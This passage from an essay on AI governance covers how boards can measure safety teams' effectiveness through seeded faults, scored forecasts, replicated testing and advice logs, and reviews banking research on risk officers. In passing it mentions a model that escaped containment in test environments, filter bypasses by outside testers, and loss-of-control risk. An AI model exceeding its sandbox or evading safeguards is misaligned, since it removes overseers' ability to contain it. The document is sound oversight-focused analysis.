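The calculation also assumes that the faults are independent. If all ten are versions of the same mistake, a team that recognises one will recognise them all. Finding all ten would then favour the good team by 1.8 to 1 instead of 357 to 1.

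The planted faults must also be about as hard to find as real ones, and the team mustn't know when an exercise is under way, because engineers who know will search harder than usual. The auditor needs a complete list of the faults to make sure none remain afterwards.

The most important limitation is that people can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of. Suppose a third of the real dangers are unfamiliar, and a team finds 90% of the familiar ones and none of the unfamiliar ones. It will score 90% in every exercise but find only 60% of the dangers. The open internet connections in Anthropic's hacking tests were probably an unfamiliar danger until July 2026.

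### Scored forecasts

A safety team's forecasts are another source of evidence, if someone records them and checks them later. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% will score 0.25.

For example, before each of ten releases, the team might put the chance that outside testers will find a reliable way past the filter within two weeks at 10%. The testers succeed four times. The team's score is

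(6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.33,

which is worse than if it had answered 50% every time. If the true chance had been 10%, the testers would have succeeded four or more times in only about 1.3% of such series, so the team was almost certainly overconfident. A board should find this worrying even if none of the ten weaknesses led to any harm.

The directors or an auditor should choose the questions, because a team that chose its own could improve its score by forecasting things it already knows. Forecasters also shouldn't control the outcome. A team that predicted a test would find no problems could make that result more likely by giving the testers less time.

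Forecasts of catastrophe are almost impossible to score usefully this way. When he joined OpenAI's nonprofit board, Paul Christiano put the risk of losing control of AI over the next year at 4%. If no such loss of control occurs, he will score 0.0016 on that forecast, and someone who said 0.1% will score 0.000001. Both scores are excellent, even though one forecast was 40 times as high as the other. Boards can score forecasts of test results, bypasses and capabilities, but can only hope that people who judge those well also judge the rare dangers well.

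### Replication by a second team

A second team could test the same model without seeing the original results. If the two teams reach different conclusions, the directors know that at least one measurement is unreliable. If they agree, capture-recapture, a method from wildlife surveys, can estimate how many problems both missed.

Suppose the company's safety team finds 12 weaknesses in a filter. A second team, working separately, finds 10, including 6 that the safety team also found. The safety team found 60% of the weaknesses on the second team's list. If it found the same share of all weaknesses, the total is about 12 / 0.6 = 20. The teams found 16 between them, so about 4 are probably undiscovered.

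Comparing two teams' findings has an advantage over planting faults, because the weaknesses are real and nobody had to think of them in advance. But both teams may have learned their methods from the same papers and colleagues. Their findings would then overlap more than those of two independent teams, and the estimate of what they had missed would be too low. The second team should include people with a different background, such as security researchers from outside the AI industry.

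Replicating every result would be very expensive. A board could ask for replication of the few results that a release depends on, plus some others chosen at random so that the safety team can't predict which ones.

### Near misses and overruled advice

A review of a near miss can address all three parts of the mandate, because investigators can trace who noticed the problem, which safeguards worked and who was free to act. Finding out what stopped the harm is particularly useful. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model stopped on its own. The safeguards hadn't contained it, so the limited damage is little evidence that the people responsible for them did their jobs well.

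Reviewers can guard against hindsight bias by showing uninvolved specialists the original evidence, without the outcome, and asking what they would have done.

The best evidence about the safety team's authority is probably a log of its advice. Each entry would give the recommendation, who accepted or overruled it, the reason and the date. The board's committee would read every entry where the team was overruled.

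A simple acceptance rate could mislead the directors by making the team look more influential than it is. Executives might accept 38 of 40 recommendations, but the 38 could be requests for extra documentation, and the two refused could be the only ones that would have delayed a launch. The team may also stop asking for things it expects executives to refuse, so the log should include drafts and withdrawn requests as well as final advice.

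A board can also use the log to judge the quality of the team's advice, though mostly when executives ignored it. If executives delay a release because the team thinks a filter is weak, nobody finds out what attackers would have done. If they release the model anyway and nothing happens, the team may still have been right, because a one-in-a-hundred danger usually doesn't materialise. The board can judge the advice more fairly by checking whether later tests found the weakness the team described.

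### Banks with stronger risk managers

These methods can help a board assess one team. Whether strong risk management reduces risk in general is a separate question, and most of the evidence on it comes from banks.

The best-known study is probably the paper by Ellul and Yerramilli, which covers 72 large American companies that own banks. Together they held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. In the revised version, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) scored each bank every year from 1994 to 2009 on six facts:

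- whether it had a chief risk officer or an equivalent;
- whether that person was an executive officer;
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives;
- how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether any independent director on the committee overseeing risk had experience in banking or finance;
- whether that committee met more often than the average.

They combined these into an index, using a statistical method that sets the weights from patterns in the data rather than anyone's opinion. Their main measure of risk was *tail risk*, the average loss in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days each year. It averaged 4.7% across the sample.

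Banks that scored higher on the index before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, higher profits and lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. An increase of one standard deviation in the index, roughly the typical distance between a bank and the average, was associated with about 11% lower tail risk. Ellul and Yerramilli urge great caution about the size of the crisis effects, because their comparison couldn't account for every difference between the banks.

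The longer period from 1995 to 2010 also made it possible to compare each bank with itself as its score changed. The same increase in the index was associated with 5% to 13% lower tail risk, depending on the method. For the average bank, this would reduce the loss on a very bad day from 4.7% to between 4.1% and 4.4%, which is useful but wouldn't save a badly exposed bank.

The 2010 version reported that banks with strong risk management held fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, which could have explained the results. In the 2012 version, this effect was no longer statistically significant once Ellul and Yerramilli controlled more flexibly for bank size, so it is less clear what the risk managers did that helped.

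### Cause and effect

A bank with cautious owners may hire a powerful risk officer and also avoid dangerous loans, so it would have a high index and low risk even if the officer achieved nothing. A bank that plans to take large risks may also hire a strong risk officer to manage them, and a simple comparison would then understate how much the officer helps.

Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with the worst losses on bad days in 1998, the year of the Russian financial crisis, had weaker risk management than other banks over the following decade and didn't strengthen it any faster. This suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is fairly fixed and shapes both its risk management and its losses.

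Ellul and Yerramilli then tried to separate the effect of risk management from that of a bank's own appetite for risk. For each bank, they predicted the strength of its risk management from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened theirs between 1998 and 2000. A bank's own caution shouldn't determine what its peers do, so a link between the predicted strength and lower risk is better evidence that risk management helps. They still found the link, but banks of similar size may have had other things in common, such as the new businesses that a 1999 law allowed them to enter. They conclude that changes in banks' appetite for risk can't explain the whole result, but believe such changes matter in practice.

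### Banks that had to appoint risk overseers

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the crisis, required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. This allowed a different kind of test, because some banks made these changes to comply with the law rather than because they had become more cautious.

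*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) studied 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. It compared the change in risk at banks that the law forced to add a risk committee or chief risk officer with the change at banks that already complied. It also compared banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it. Neither method showed that risk committees or chief risk officers reduced risk, and there was weak evidence that chief risk officers increased it. Risk fell after the law passed, but the fall wasn't linked to these appointments. Other parts of the law could have hidden a small effect of the appointments.

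This doesn't directly contradict the earlier study, because Balasubramanyan and colleagues tested whether a committee or risk officer existed, whereas Ellul and Yerramilli tried to measure how strong they were. A bank can obey the law by appointing a risk officer who has no power. The two groups also defined risk officers differently. Ellul and Yerramilli included some chief credit and compliance officers, and by their definition every bank in the sample had a risk officer by 2008.

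The more recent *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) separates banks that chose to have a risk committee from banks that the law forced to adopt one. The forced adopters showed no reduction in risk. Banks that had adopted one voluntarily before the law had lower risk, especially if their committees had more expertise. This could mean that a committee works better when the company wants it, or that careful companies are the ones that volunteer.

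Stulz and colleagues also interviewed committee chairs and concluded that the committees actively monitored managers rather than just approving their proposals. The chairs were describing their own work, so they were unlikely to call it a formality. They revealed more when they complained that tasks required by regulators left them less time for other monitoring.

Appointing a risk officer might even do harm. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) examines why banks' holdings of new and untested derivatives soared after many banks appointed chief risk officers. It suggests that the officers favoured derivatives because they arrived with the aim of getting the highest return for a given risk. Kim Pernell said in an American Sociological Association press release that the officers saw derivatives as a way to bring risk up to the edge of the allowable limits. She added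 that other managers may have let down their guard because someone else was now watching the risk.

AI developers could have the same problem. A safety team may come to see its job as helping each product barely pass its tests, while engineers elsewhere stop worrying about safety because there is a team for it. A board could look for this by checking how close the company's models are to their limits at release, and whether that margin is shrinking.

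The banking research is most useful to a board on the question of authority. Directors can easily find out whether their head of safety is an executive officer, how that person's pay compares with the chief executive's, and whether anyone on the committee understands AI. The evidence that these things reduce risk is moderate at best, and there is much weaker evidence that a new committee or job title is enough to do so. An AI developer's board therefore shouldn't treat creating either one as an achievement in itself.

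### Power's objection to risk appetite

In enterprise risk management, an organisation tries to manage all its risks together and keep them within one appetite. Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, argues in *The risk management of nothing* (2009) that the security this provides is limited at best and illusory at worst.

Eight to Late's *The illusion of enterprise risk management* (2012), a blog review that quotes Power's paper at length, compares enterprise risk management to a thermostat. Staff set a limit, watch a reading and correct it when it passes the limit. When this fails, companies tend to blame poor implementation or office politics and leave the design unchanged. Power thinks the design has three flaws.

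Power doubts that an organisation has a single appetite for risk. Sales staff and auditors will disagree about what is acceptable, and a figure approved by the board can hide the disagreement. He would rather treat appetite as a continuing negotiation between people with different values.

Power also thinks the approach favours work that can be documented. Employees fill in registers, collect evidence and tick boxes, which takes up time and makes them feel safe. He calls this a "cognitively comfortable world". Imagining what else could go wrong is uncomfortable and harder to document, so people do less of it.

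His remaining objection is that controls designed for one unit at a time miss how units are connected to each other and to the outside world. He recommends learning from business continuity management, the planning that keeps an organisation running through a disaster, because it brings together specialists from different fields. At an AI developer, a biologist, a security engineer and a product manager could spend a day working through how a harmless-looking test might damage another company.

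Anthropic's hacking tests illustrate the danger of relying on records, since evidence of real attacks went unnoticed in the company's files. But staff could find the attacks quickly only because the company had kept those files, which is a reply to Power. Without records, a board has little to check anyone's judgement against, though records can't replace that judgement.

His proposal for a negotiated appetite has a similar weakness. Discussion may well bring out dangers that a form would miss. But if product managers and safety staff keep renegotiating what is acceptable, the directors can never say that either group went too far. A board needs a fixed limit to hold people to, and it can still ask what disagreements lay behind it.

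The banking evidence counts somewhat against the bleakest reading of Power, that risk management is purely ceremonial, because a purely ceremonial system shouldn't be linked to lower losses. But Ellul and Yerramilli measured rank, pay, experience and meetings, not the quality of risk registers. Their results suggest that powerful risk managers may help, but give no reason to think that more paperwork does.

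Power's later work is more open to the possibility that people can use these systems well. Power's *Artefacts of risk management* describes staff "sometimes resisting and sometimes succumbing" to the pressure to make everything auditable. An essay published by LSE treats the strength of that pressure as a question for research. Marshall et al. (2018), in *A futility perversity and jeopardy critique of risk appetite*, complain that academics have criticised the concept of risk appetite far too little, given its support from regulators and professional bodies.

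A board can test for this problem at its own company by picking twenty entries from the risk register and asking the safety team which decision each one changed. If the team can name a delayed release, a rebuilt filter or a cancelled test for several of them, the register is somewhat useful. If every entry led only to another entry, Power's description probably fits.

### The missing study of AI developers

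No published study seems to have measured the strength of AI developers' safety teams over many years and compared it with how much harm or loss of control followed. Public grades of developers come closest, but they mostly assess policies and disclosure.

Such a study would be difficult. Ellul and Yerramilli had data on 72 banks, covering up to 16 years for each, and daily share prices. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and most of their safety teams are a few years old. With so few companies, researchers couldn't separate the effect of a strong safety team from differences in size, products or leadership. They also have no agreed measure of the outcome. The number of reported incidents depends on how hard a company looks for them and how honestly it reports them, so the most careful developer could easily appear to be the worst.

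Ellul and Yerramilli took most of their information from the annual reports and shareholder documents of listed banks. If OpenAI and Anthropic go public, similar documents should show who their best-paid executives are and how often their board committees meet. Researchers could then build a comparable index, but they would still lack a good measure of risk to compare it with.

Developers could run smaller experiments sooner. A company with 400 test environments could choose 200 at random for a second safety check, then have auditors count the faults in both groups. The groups would start out similar, so a large difference would be good evidence that the check works. But serious faults may be too rare for this. If four environments without the second check were open to the internet, compared with two that had it, the difference could easily be chance. The auditors would have to count something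 more common, such as missing verification records, and the board would have to judge how closely those relate to real danger.
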